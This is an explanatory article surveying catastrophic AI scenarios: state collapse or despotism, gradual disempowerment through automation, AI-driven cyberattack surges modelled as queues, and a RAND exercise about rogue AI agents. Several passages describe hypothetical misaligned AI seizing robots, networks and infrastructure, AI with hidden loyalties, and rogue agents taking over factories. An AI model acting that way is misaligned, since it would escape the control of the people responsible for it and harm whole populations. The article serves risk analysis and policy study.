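# Catastrophic AI scenarios of state destabilisation and robot takeover

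## What is meant by state destabilisation and robot takeover

Some researchers, technology executives and defence analysts think that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a national government to break down, or let a small group of people, or AI systems themselves, take power with the help of robots. State destabilisation means a lasting loss of a state's ability to raise revenue, keep order, protect people or command obedience, or the illegal capture of those powers. Robot takeover means using robots to seize decisive power over a country or the world, whether people or AI systems direct the robots. AI has not yet caused either. Many of the scenarios depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do any intellectual task a person can do. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, notes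 that AGI remains hypothetical and that researchers still dispute its definition.

### What a state has to be able to do

The usual definition of a state comes from a 1919 lecture by the German sociologist Max Weber, who described it as the one body that can claim a monopoly of legitimate force within a territory. No state has a complete monopoly, since gangs and rebels use force too. A working state has a near-monopoly, meaning that it can overpower almost anyone who challenges it and most people think it has the right to.

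A state needs more than weapons to stay in control. It must raise revenue to pay soldiers and police. It must also keep records of people and property, run courts, and get remote provinces to follow national laws. Most people must accept the state as legitimate, because a police force is normally far too small to compel a whole population that refuses to pay taxes or obey. Cheap robot police might change that, which is much of the reason robots are relevant to this subject. These abilities depend on each other. For example, a government that cannot collect taxes will soon be unable to pay its army, and the army will then stop protecting tax collectors before long.

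States also depend on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people might slowly lose influence to AI, draws on the historian Charles Tilly to argue that this dependence gave rulers a reason to fund schools and extend political rights. If that is right, some of what people value in modern states is a by-product of the state's need for its citizens, and could weaken without anyone attacking the state.

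The word "lasting" in the definition excludes temporary crises, even frightening ones. A blackout, a bank run or the fall of a cabinet does not count as state destabilisation if the courts are sitting and the tax office is collecting taxes a few months later. There is no sharp cut-off, so some cases will be arguable.

### Collapse and despotism

A state can fail its people by being too weak or too strong. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) draws on Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that free societies occupy a "narrow corridor" between two kinds of Leviathan, Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. An absent Leviathan is too weak to provide basic services, keep order or protect rights, while a despotic Leviathan is strong enough to suppress society and individual freedom. The corridor is narrow partly because state and society both keep trying to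 expand their power, and partly because new technology can shift the balance between them from outside.

*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) assigns countries to these types. The Democratic Republic of the Congo is the example of an absent Leviathan, and its final scores are about 3.2 for state power and 3.2 for the power of society. China after 1949 and Iran after 1979 are despotic, while the United Kingdom and the United States end up inside the corridor. Colombia, with about 5.7 for the state and 6.4 for society, is a "paper Leviathan", a state that looks stronger in law than it is in practice. The scores come from language models, so they are more useful as illustrations of the categories than as measurements.

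Bullock and colleagues think AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. The push towards despotism comes from easier monitoring. Police officers now review footage after someone reports a crime, whereas an AI model can monitor every camera feed continuously, which would let a state detect and punish every minor offence. Their example is a 2022 recall in which the American road safety regulator made Tesla stop its driving software from rolling slowly through stop signs. Human drivers often do this and officers mostly let it go, but the regulator could see every instance when software did it.

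The same tools push states towards collapse when people outside government use them. AI could help people create financial structures and false identities that officials cannot see through, and billions of AI agents acting for their users could generate more activity than any government agency can follow. Organisations that run on AI might also outperform the government, which would weaken its legitimacy.

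The pushes towards collapse and despotism could cancel out, since tax inspectors get AI systems as well as tax evaders. Bullock and colleagues expect something like an arms race, whose outcome depends on which side adopts the tools faster, and governments are often slow. In one case they cite, inspectors confirmed that firms a model had flagged as fraudulent did not exist, but the tax department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the results. Such delays make collapse somewhat more plausible and AI-driven despotism somewhat less so. The whole account is theoretical. It gives reasons to expect pressure in both directions but no estimate of how strong that pressure is.

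Illegal capture needs separate treatment because a captured state may still work well. After a successful coup, the state can still pay pensions and the police can still respond to calls, but the people giving the orders took power unlawfully. Such a state has usually moved towards despotism. A government that lawfully expands surveillance has also moved towards despotism, but this does not count as state destabilisation unless its leaders later break the law to take or keep power. Collapse and capture can also make each other more likely. A regime that fears collapse may turn violent, and local leaders who lose faith in the central government may start raising their own forces.

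### Who directs a takeover, and how fast it happens

In these scenarios, a robot is any machine that senses and acts on the physical world under software control, such as a drone, a self-driving vehicle or a factory arm. Humanoids, which are robots with a roughly human body, are just one type, and a takeover might not involve them.

Robot takeover overlaps with AI takeover, in which AI systems seize decisive power against the wishes of the people responsible for them. A general who seizes the capital with obedient drones has carried out a robot takeover but not an AI takeover. If an AI system gained control of a country by hacking its banks and blackmailing its ministers, that would be an AI takeover without robots.

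*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classifies AI risks partly by whether they arise from humans, AI or both, and treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. Combining these distinctions gives four kinds of scenario.

| | Sudden | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| People direct it | A few people use AI and armed robots in place of the soldiers and officials a coup has always needed | A government or company comes to own the AI and robots that do most work and policing, and everyone else loses leverage |
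| AI systems direct it | Misaligned AI, pursuing aims its developers did not intend, takes control of robots, networks and infrastructure | AI systems make more and more of the decisions in the economy, the state and culture until people can no longer change course |

The bottom right-hand case fits the table loosely, since it could happen without any AI system trying to take over. Competition alone could lead firms and governments to hand over decisions to AI systems one at a time. Mixed cases are also hard to classify. An AI system with a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve one particular person, would appear to be acting alone while carrying out a human plan.

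Who is in charge matters in practice. Smith and colleagues ran a two-hour exercise four times, in which participants played senior American officials during a huge cyberattack. The participants wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent. This suggests that officials who misidentify the attacker could choose a badly wrong response. The exercise does not show how likely such an attack is, because the scenario assumed one. The speed of a takeover also matters, because a sudden seizure is hard to miss but leaves little time to react, while a gradual one may leave years to react without anyone ever feeling obliged to act.

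Other authors sort the risks by cause. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists malicious use, competitive races, organisational accidents and rogue AI. *Catastrophic AI Scenarios* (Eisenpress, 2024) uses three headings: bad actors, systemic risks and rogue AI. These lists help in deciding what to prevent, but several causes can contribute to the same takeover. For instance, a race might lead a company to neglect security, and a thief might then steal its model and use it in a coup.

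### How takeover differs from extinction and from ordinary harm

Takeover and human extinction are different outcomes, though people often conflate them. Chin calls a risk catastrophic if it threatens widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption to the global social and political order, and existential if it threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar distinction and add that a permanent dystopia would be an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived.

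A worldwide robot takeover could leave everyone alive and still be an existential catastrophe if people could never reverse it. A takeover of one country that its citizens or neighbours reversed after ten years would be a smaller disaster. An engineered pandemic could kill most of humanity without anyone taking control. The collapse of a small state might fall short of Chin's threshold for catastrophe, though it would ruin the lives of its people.

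Serious but recoverable harms, such as job losses, fraud, cyberattacks and misinformation, are less severe than all of these because they leave states and human control intact. Even AGI might bring no more than this. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists "Not much" first among the outcomes that might follow AGI, describing a future in which AI progress hits bottlenecks, competitors catch up and governments cope.

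Carvalho (2025), of the University of Oxford, says that fears of killer robots have overshadowed the political and economic risks of AI. In his worst case, AGI concentrates the world economy in very few hands and breaks democratic institutions. He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome, and accepts that AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

### Where the claims come from

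The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 Czech play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, in which robots revolt. Čapek took it from *robota*, meaning forced labour. The play's robots are made of artificial flesh rather than metal, and a factory sells them worldwide as workers and soldiers.

In the play, people use robots against other people before the robots revolt. Robot soldiers massacre 700,000 citizens in occupied territory, apparently on their commander's orders, and robot infantry fires on a crowd during a rebellion in Madrid. Meanwhile, people have become superfluous and have stopped having children. Universities petition for limits on production, but the shareholders refuse and governments want more robots for their armies. The robots then revolt, seizing firearms, telegraphs, radio stations, railways and ships before they order the killing of all mankind. The play is not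 evidence that any of this can happen, but it does show how early someone connected the military and commercial demand for robots with the danger from them.

The modern claim about states has a different emphasis. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, made it in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, which also concerns the bargain between states and citizens. In *Policymakers need a plan to contain AI or risk dire consequences*, a short article for the British political magazine The House, he predicted the steepest fall ever in the "cost" of power, as abilities now limited to governments and billionaires become available to everyone. He thought this threatened "the foundations of the nation state itself". His fear is mainly of the absent Leviathan, where too many people can do too much.

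In RAND's *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that a software update might one day put millions of robots under hostile control, though they expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most contexts.

### Five assumptions, and what AI can do now

For all their differences, the catastrophic scenarios need the same five conditions in some form.

- Capability: AI systems can do the work the scenario requires, such as hacking, planning, persuading or fighting.
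- Access: the people or AI systems behind the takeover can get control of the necessary models, networks and machines.
- Motive: someone, or some AI system, has an aim that leads them to seize power or break the state.
- Physical reach: they can affect the material world through robots, weapons, infrastructure or people who obey them.
- Weak defence: governments, companies and other AI systems fail to notice, stop or reverse what is happening in time.

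Some scenarios require only a weaker form of a condition. In a gradual loss of control, the motive may be just a wish to cut costs. In a coup, a few insiders may already have the access that an outsider would have to steal.

The five conditions are not independent. An AI system that is very good at hacking, for example, gains access more easily and also weakens the defence. Multiplying the conditions' separate probabilities can therefore give a figure that is much too low. If each condition had an even chance, multiplying would give about 3 per cent. The opposite mistake is to assume that the other four conditions will hold if an AI system is capable enough.

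AI capabilities have advanced quickly. In early 2025, Bullock and colleagues cited as a recent advance an AI system that solved four of six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). AI also did practical software work in the checking, as Sutherland used the coding agent Claude Code to run checks on all 175,187 modules of the proof on the day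 it came out (*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). In cyber operations, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported no break-in to a live system and see no immediate threat to the public. The newer "post-quantum" standards are unaffected, and both companies now plan to move to them in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

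## How automation could weaken a state's revenue and its need for citizens

A government could lose its grip on a country, or its interest in the people who live there, without anyone attacking it. Several authors describe a slow route that starts when employers replace workers with AI because it is cheaper. The argument has four steps:

1. States depend on their people for labour, taxes, military service and everyday consent.
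2. AI and robots take over most of that work, including much of the work of governing and policing.
3. Rulers then have less practical reason to educate, pay or listen to the public.
4. The public also has less means of resisting, because strikes, tax refusal and disobedience only hurt a state that needs the people involved.

A state could collapse if it ran short of money. If it instead had plenty of money and did not need its citizens, it could still perform all its functions, but might stop performing many of them for ordinary people.

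### Four versions of the argument

Suleyman describes a bargain in which citizens let the state control the police and the army, and in return the state keeps the peace and makes prosperity possible. His publisher, Penguin, calls this the "grand bargain of the nation-state". Suleyman thinks governments were already struggling to keep their side. By his account, more countries have moved away from democracy than towards it since 2010, and trust in government has fallen, especially in the United States. He thinks AI would add to the strain by automating jobs, although in The House he also predicted a colossal boost in wealth.

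Suleyman proposes a stronger state that helps to build the technology and can stall it at choke points. Gardels points out in *Containing AI In Open Societies*, a review of the book for the magazine Noema, that widely available AI erodes the legitimacy of any authority that might control it, so the state would have to get stronger while the technology was making it weaker. Suleyman is aware of this problem. He and his co-author Michael Bhaskar accept that each of the extreme outcomes they describe may be unlikely, but argue that even a small chance deserves serious attention.

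*Gradual Disempowerment* focuses more on why institutions serve people at all. People influence institutions explicitly, by voting, striking or boycotting, and implicitly, because institutions cannot run without them. The implicit influence is easy to overlook because every state so far has had it. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its security forces, and they can refuse an order or stand aside while someone else overthrows the government.

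Competition alone could erode this influence, and expectations can speed up the loss. If an occupation looks likely to disappear, fewer people train for it and firms invest in AI instead, which makes the replacement more likely. In a mild outcome, people might end up richer than they are now, living on investments or government payments, while making a shrinking share of economic decisions. In a severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people cannot afford necessities, even though the country looks wealthy in economic statistics.

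In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten those organisations' hold on power. They think AI would undermine both reasons. They expect large office-based firms to stop hiring junior staff, then lay off the ones they have, and then work upwards through management as AI improves. They call this "pyramid replacement", and concede that regulation, unions and inertia could slow it down. They also argue that once a government gets most of its revenue from AI companies, it earns little by educating future workers. This is their reply to the common objection that parents will always want human teachers, because even if parents do, someone still has to fund the schools.

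In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts the usual picture of a single decisive catastrophe with an accumulative one, in which many smaller AI-driven disruptions weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In her illustrative scenario, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and new ones have not appeared at scale. Basic income has fallen short because of political constraints and corporate resistance to the necessary taxes. Disinformation, insecure household devices and surveillance have also worn down trust. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents, markets crash, riots spread and regional conflicts grow into wars.

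Kasirzadeh invented these figures for a thought experiment, so they are not forecasts. The example illustrates how job loss could do great damage even if it would not destroy a state by itself. A country with high unemployment and little trust in its government might be unable to recover from a blackout that a healthier country would get through. Her scenario ends with an absent Leviathan, a state too weak to do its job, whereas Drago and Laine's ends with a despotic one. *Gradual Disempowerment* mostly suggests a despotic outcome too.

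### When automation would cost a government money

Whether the state runs short of money is partly a matter of arithmetic. In a simple model, revenue is

R = tL × labour income + tK × capital income

where R is revenue, tL is the tax rate on labour income (mostly wages) and tK is the tax rate on capital income (profits, rents and interest). Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income. Workers earn 60 and the state takes 30 per cent of it, while owners of capital earn 40 and the state takes 15 per cent. Revenue is 18 + 6 = 24. The split is realistic for the United States, where *Gradual Disempowerment* puts labour's share at around 60 per cent of national output for over a century. The tax rates are only illustrative.

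| | Labour income | Capital income | Revenue | Part of revenue that comes from labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 40 | 24 | 75% |
| No growth, wages halve | 30 | 70 | 19.5 | 46% |
| Output doubles, wages unchanged | 60 | 140 | 39 | 46% |
| Output doubles, wages halve | 30 | 170 | 34.5 | 26% |

If output stays at 100 and labour's share falls to 30, the state loses almost a fifth of its revenue, because income moves from a heavily taxed group to a lightly taxed one. But if output doubles while workers still earn 60, revenue rises by more than 60 per cent. Output has to grow by about 23 per cent to bring revenue back to 24 if labour's share is 30 per cent. Even if labour income disappeared, growth of 60 per cent would be enough.

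Spending matters too, since people without wages need support. In the last row of the table, workers have lost 30 in pay, or 21 after tax, while the state has gained 10.5 in revenue. The state could therefore replace half of workers' after-tax loss without cutting anything else. To replace all of it, the state would have to raise the tax rate on capital from 15 to about 21 per cent. That increase is large but conceivable, so in a fast-growing economy the obstacle would be more political than arithmetical.

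Taxing AI companies could face serious political obstacles. Drago and Laine argue that a country that taxed them to pay for a basic income could fall behind countries that did not. Owners might also move their profits abroad. If half of all capital income escaped tax in the case without growth, revenue would fall to 14.25, about 40 per cent below the starting point of 24. If the same share escaped tax but output doubled and wages stayed the same, revenue would be 28.5, still comfortably above the starting point.

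The model also assumes that the capital income arises in the country that lost the wages. A country that hosts data centres and the companies running them can tax that income, but one that rents its AI from abroad might lose the wages and gain very little to tax in return. The fiscal version of the argument therefore looks strongest for countries without an AI industry of their own. The model leaves out sales taxes and borrowing, and treats growth as independent of tax rates.

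Growth protects the public's leverage much less than it protects revenue. Labour's share of revenue falls from 75 to 46 per cent when wages halve without growth, and it falls by the same amount when output doubles and wages stay put. The state therefore depends less on workers even if AI companies keep its revenue high. Taxing capital more heavily reduces labour's share further. In the case without growth, a capital tax rate of about 21.4 per cent would restore revenue to 24, but only 37.5 per cent of it would then come from labour. *Gradual Disempowerment* makes a similar objection to redistribution in general, arguing that people who live on state payments lose economic influence over the state while it gains economic influence over them.

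That objection is important, but it probably overstates how closely political influence follows tax payments. Pensioners pay little tax on wages, yet governments still court them because they vote. The argument holds only if votes also lose their influence. This could happen through manipulation, because AI systems take over the real decisions, or because a government with automated security forces can ignore an election result.

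### What oil-rich states show

Some countries already get much of their income from oil, gas or mineral rents rather than from their people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states. Drago and Laine base much of their argument on the "resource curse", the finding that countries rich in natural resources tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies. They argue this happens because a ruler who can sell oil has little reason to build up a population worth taxing.

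Their most dramatic example is the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has over $24 trillion of untapped minerals, yet an estimated 73.5 per cent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. This is weak evidence for the mechanism because minerals produce no revenue until they are mined, and the country has also suffered decades of war and political upheaval, which could explain most of the poverty.

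A comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, which Drago and Laine quote at length, shows that ordinary people can fare very differently under autocracies with similar resource rents. Both countries had rents of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each spent decades under a single autocrat who took power in the 1970s, when both were very poor. In Oman, public services grew rapidly, and child deaths per thousand live births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's circle kept the money, and the figure fell only from 263 to 109.

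Eibl and Hertog think the difference comes from the threats rulers faced. They expect rulers of oil states who face no threat to enrich themselves and provide little welfare. Where a revolt was a real possibility, as in Oman and most of the other Gulf monarchies, rulers bought support with public services. Drago and Laine accept this but are not reassured, because a future ruler might feel no such threat. They expect AI surveillance to detect nearly every serious plot and cheap autonomous drones to defeat armed uprisings.

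Norway is the best-known exception to the resource curse. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person, and the country has the second-highest score on the United Nations' Human Development Index. But Norway was a stable democracy with a capable, fairly honest bureaucracy long before it found oil. Masi and Ricciuti (2019) found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

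The revenue figures also suggest that institutions matter more than dependence on resources. Norway gets about 30 per cent of state revenue from oil and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining, yet they have had very different outcomes. Drago and Laine propose watching for when ordinary countries' budgets start to resemble those of resource states. Corporate taxes made up only 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, compared with the 75 per cent that Saudi Arabia gets from oil. Such a resemblance would be a useful warning that a government no longer depends on its workers but, given Norway's experience, a poor predictor of how badly it will treat them.

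It is unclear how far the resource curse applies to AI. One reason for optimism is that many of the countries most likely to get rich from AI are established democracies, which oil did not corrupt. However, most Norwegians kept working and paying taxes after the oil arrived, so Norway's experience doesn't show what happens when a state can do without its people's labour. Unlike AI, oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries. Every oil state has also needed human soldiers and officials. There is no historical precedent for a state that doesn't need them, and the resource curse could understate the danger.

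### Whether job loss leads to unrest

Much depends on how people respond to losing their work, because public anger could break a state or protect its citizens' position. Suleyman claims a strong correlation between political violence, widening inequality and a lack of social mobility. He is probably right that they go together, but this does not show that one causes another. Badly governed countries often have all three, and bad government might be the cause.

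*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites two clearer cases of machines provoking violence: the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machinery in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of 1830 to 1834, in which rioters attacked threshing machines. In both cases, people organised against machines they expected to take their living. But these revolts often had only a short-lived direct effect, as Jedlička acknowledges, and the British state survived them.

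We can't estimate from the correlation or the riots how much more rioting, or how many more votes for radical parties, to expect if unemployment rises by, say, ten percentage points. To estimate that, researchers would need to compare similar districts that automation reached at different times, and separate its effect from those of trade, recession and migration. Historical riots are a poor substitute for this comparison because we tend to remember the places where people broke machines better than the places where they found other jobs.

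Opposition to AI has so far been mostly peaceful. Jedlička's examples include hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage AI systems by corrupting their training data, and the 2023 American screenwriters' strike, which sought rules on the use of AI. He accepts that the protests are too small to stop AI from spreading, but gives two reasons why they might grow. Many of the workers at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. The public may also react to whatever it believes is causing layoffs, so a company that blames AI for its own bad decisions could provoke anger at AI even if the technology had replaced nobody.

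Fear of revolt seems to have made Oman's government more generous, and strikes and protests might do the same in countries facing mass automation. Such unrest would not necessarily destabilise the state, but it could if the government neither made concessions nor policed it effectively, or used so much force that its own supporters deserted it.

### Would people really let it happen?

Jedlička's main objection is that the gradual scenarios treat society as passive. He finds that the feedback loops in Kasirzadeh's paper and *Gradual Disempowerment* only make things worse. For example, corporate wealth buys political influence, which produces more corporate wealth. Neither paper includes much feedback in the other direction, such as job losses that lead to protests, new laws and slower automation. He thinks this reflects a belief that technology develops by its own logic and society adjusts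 to it.

Jedlička lists several mechanisms that could disrupt a smooth decline. People act on their interpretation of events, as when a false rumour of insolvency starts a bank run that makes the bank fail. Interpretations can also turn into movements, which provoke opponents. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, facing "anti-AI radicals" who have lost theirs. Early decisions can also be hard to undo. Britain settled its railway "gauge war" with an Act of Parliament in 1846, and choices about AI that look minor now might have equally lasting effects.

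The European Union, with its strong tradition of social protection, might also absorb job losses better than the United States, and the Communist Party could slow or redirect AI in China. These differences between countries are a real problem for *Gradual Disempowerment*, which predicts a global and permanent loss of human influence.

Jedlička also proposes the idea of a "social singularity", a sudden break in how society behaves, caused by people expecting AI to transform the world, whether or not it has done so yet. In his view, fear of advanced AI could redirect its development before the technology arrives, which might prevent the predicted disempowerment.

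*Gradual Disempowerment*, written over a year earlier, anticipates part of this. It argues that people may fail to notice and stop the process because the economy, culture and the state, which usually correct one another, are all under pressure at once. For instance, voters might ask the state to protect jobs, but companies growing rich on AI would be lobbying the same state and shaping voters' opinions. A country that held back would also have to worry about rivals that had not. On this view, resistance is likely but may not be enough.

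The historical cases fit that reply better than they fit Jedlička's broader conclusion. The Luddites and the Swing rioters mobilised, as he says people will, but mechanisation went ahead anyway. His criticism is also a little unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose scenario contains plenty of protest and conflict, although they come after the blackout and only speed up the collapse. But Jedlička is right that she does not explain why millions of people who lost their jobs years earlier had not already forced a change of policy.

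Early resistance has much better prospects than late resistance, because strikes and tax revolts are powerful while employers and governments still need people. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a simplified model, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise during the first part of automation and collapse before it is complete. If that is right, workers would have the most leverage while their wages were still rising and they had little reason to protest. But this is only a model, and Jedlička's point about expectations is a reason to doubt that workers would wait, since people can organise against losses they foresee as well as losses they have suffered.

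Jedlička does not rule out the gradual scenarios. He accepts that events could follow them for a long time before unrest broke out, seemingly without warning, and that a government that crushed such an uprising might entrench the existing order for decades.

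## How AI-driven attacks could exceed a government's ability to respond

A government can also lose control if it faces more attacks on computer networks than its technicians and investigators have time to handle. AI could cause this by doing much of the work of an intrusion, so attackers need less money and skill. More people then attack, and each tries more targets. Investigators take longer to work out who is responsible, partly because unrelated attackers use the same tools. Repair teams fall behind because attackers can start more copies of a program faster than a country can train specialists. If the systems that pay soldiers, collect taxes or supply water stay down, the state starts to lose the abilities it depends on.

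### Why a backlog can grow without limit

Suppose a country's response teams can repair 100 serious incidents a week. If 80 arrive, the teams keep up. If 120 arrive, 20 a week go unrepaired, and after a year the backlog is 1,040. In general,

B(t) = B₀ + (a − r)t

where B(t) is the backlog after t weeks, B₀ is the backlog at the start, a is the number of incidents arriving each week and r is the number the teams can repair. As long as a stays above r, the backlog never settles at any level. A new victim at the end of that year would wait more than ten weeks for help.

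Delays start before the average rate of attacks reaches the government's capacity to repair the damage, because attacks come in bursts. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with random arrivals and random repair times, the average number of open cases is ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the arrival rate a divided by the repair capacity r. That gives 4 open cases at 80 per cent of capacity, 19 at 95 per cent and 99 at 99 per cent.

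Unrepaired incidents can also cause new ones, for example when an attacker uses stolen passwords to get into a supplier's customers. Suppose every 100 unrepaired incidents cause two more each week. A backlog of 1,040 would then add about 21 a week. Even if outside attacks fell back to 80 a week, the total would still be just over 100 and the backlog would keep growing. A temporary surge could therefore do lasting damage if it went on long enough.

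Better defence can reverse all this, either by blocking attacks or by speeding up repairs. The table leaves out the knock-on incidents.

| | Attacks per week | Share blocked | Incidents to repair | Repairs possible | Weekly change in an existing backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge, no new defences | 120 | 0% | 120 | 100 | +20 |
| Better prevention | 120 | 25% | 90 | 100 | −10 |
| Better prevention and faster repair | 120 | 25% | 90 | 130 | −40 |
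| Much larger surge | 800 | 25% | 600 | 130 | +470 |
| Much larger surge, very good prevention | 800 | 95% | 40 | 100 | −60 |

Stopping a backlog from growing is easier than clearing it. A backlog of 1,040 takes two years to clear at 10 a week and six months at 40 a week. Prevention also works much better than hiring in a very large surge, because it removes a percentage of the attacks, however many there are, while each extra repair team adds only a fixed number of repairs.

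The model treats all incidents alike, but real agencies would restore a hospital before a shoe shop. A backlog of several thousand shops would not bring down a state. Attackers might also run out of targets worth attacking. The calculation shows how a government could fall behind, but whether it fails depends on which systems are still waiting to be restored.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Attacks increased in autumn 2026. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in the coming months. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen a marked rise since September,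 as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*.

The NCSC found no new techniques behind the rise. Attackers were using AI hacking tools, many of them originally meant to test an organisation's own defences, to exploit weaknesses that defenders already knew about. The tools work faster, cost less and search more thoroughly than people working unaided. They are also easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that later versions might be stealthier. It thinks ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen.

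Good practice protects only the organisations that follow it. If half of the targets take precautions that stop 95 per cent of attacks, and the other half take none, then 420 out of 800 attacks get through, over four times what the repair teams in the example can handle. The NCSC's annual review, which Martin (2026) covered in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months*, suggests that neglect is common, as even hackers with links to foreign governments often got in through flaws that already had a fix.

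The finding about old techniques may not hold for long either. On 1 December, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) told all organisations to reconsider their risk. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) says the NCSC did so because two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute has built, a practice network with no deliberately planted flaw. If criminals get models that good, patching known weaknesses will protect their targets less well than it does now.

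The clearest numbers come from Japan, where companies must report leaks of personal data to a government commission within three to five days of discovering them. The commission received fewer than 200 reports a month from April to June 2026, then 830 in the first 16 days of October, at least seven times the spring's daily rate. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) counts 2,094 reports since April, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year. About seven in ten of the October cases affected fewer than 100,000 people, but four affected more than 10 million each.

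These figures probably overstate the number of separate attacks, because a single break-in at a cloud provider can require many of its customers to file reports. Nippon.com suggests that AI tools helped with many of the breaches but gives no count. AI is only part of the explanation. Experts cited in *Japan's Cyberattack Surge Tests Its Push to Strengthen Defenses* (Anderson, O'Neill and Gale, 2026) think it helps criminals exploit Japan's outdated systems and get past the language barrier.

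The Japanese government was slow at first. On 12 October, *Japan govt struggling to address cyberattacks on companies* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) described it as struggling with the leaks. *A spate of cyber attacks has rocked Japan* (Martins, 2026) reported that the ruling party was calling for an emergency taskforce by 23 October. By the end of the month, the prime minister was speeding up plans for national cyber defence. Meanwhile, hackers had breached an official website for electricity and gas trading information.

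The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public warning of 5 December, describes AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against several US critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that an executive order tells agencies to use "super intelligence" as their term for AI, so the FBI's title does not refer to an AI that surpasses people. An earlier FBI alert, reprinted in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), says that one AI tool lets people with very little expertise attack many targets at once, and that some intruders gained high-level access in under three hours. The tool's developer withdrew it in October, but copies still circulate.

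Defenders are automating too. The FBI advises organisations to let their systems cut off intruders automatically and have staff review the decision afterwards, which would greatly increase r in the queue model. Britain has put £60 million into the first phase of a national network of defensive AI agents, and a trial of AI on the government's own networks found hundreds of possible security problems. The NCSC expects defenders to keep a "structural advantage" because they own the systems and can change them. But in September Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thought AI would favour attackers in the short term because autonomous defences were not yet mature enough to rely on. Both views could be right if the defences improve quickly, but defenders could struggle until then.

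### What officials did in RAND's exercise

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, published in October 2025, examined what a government would do if it did not know who was attacking, which none of these counts show. Smith and colleagues ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with a different group each time. The 50 players included seven current or former senior officials, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior group that advises the American president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The scenario was set 12 to 18 months in the future, with technology and politics much as they were when the exercise was run.

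In the first turn, the players learned that a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening worldwide, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, investigators had traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents. The agents, whose motive was unknown, were spreading through networks around the world and taking over factories.

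Attribution mattered so much mainly because each suspect called for a different approach to China, and the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. Players regarded an attack by China as an act of war, and wanted to move quickly to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. For a terrorist attack, players wanted a broad coalition that included China. For an attack by a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks.

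Players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as better defending critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Not knowing whether more attacks were coming pushed them towards more aggressive action, which is worrying because a government under attack will rarely know.

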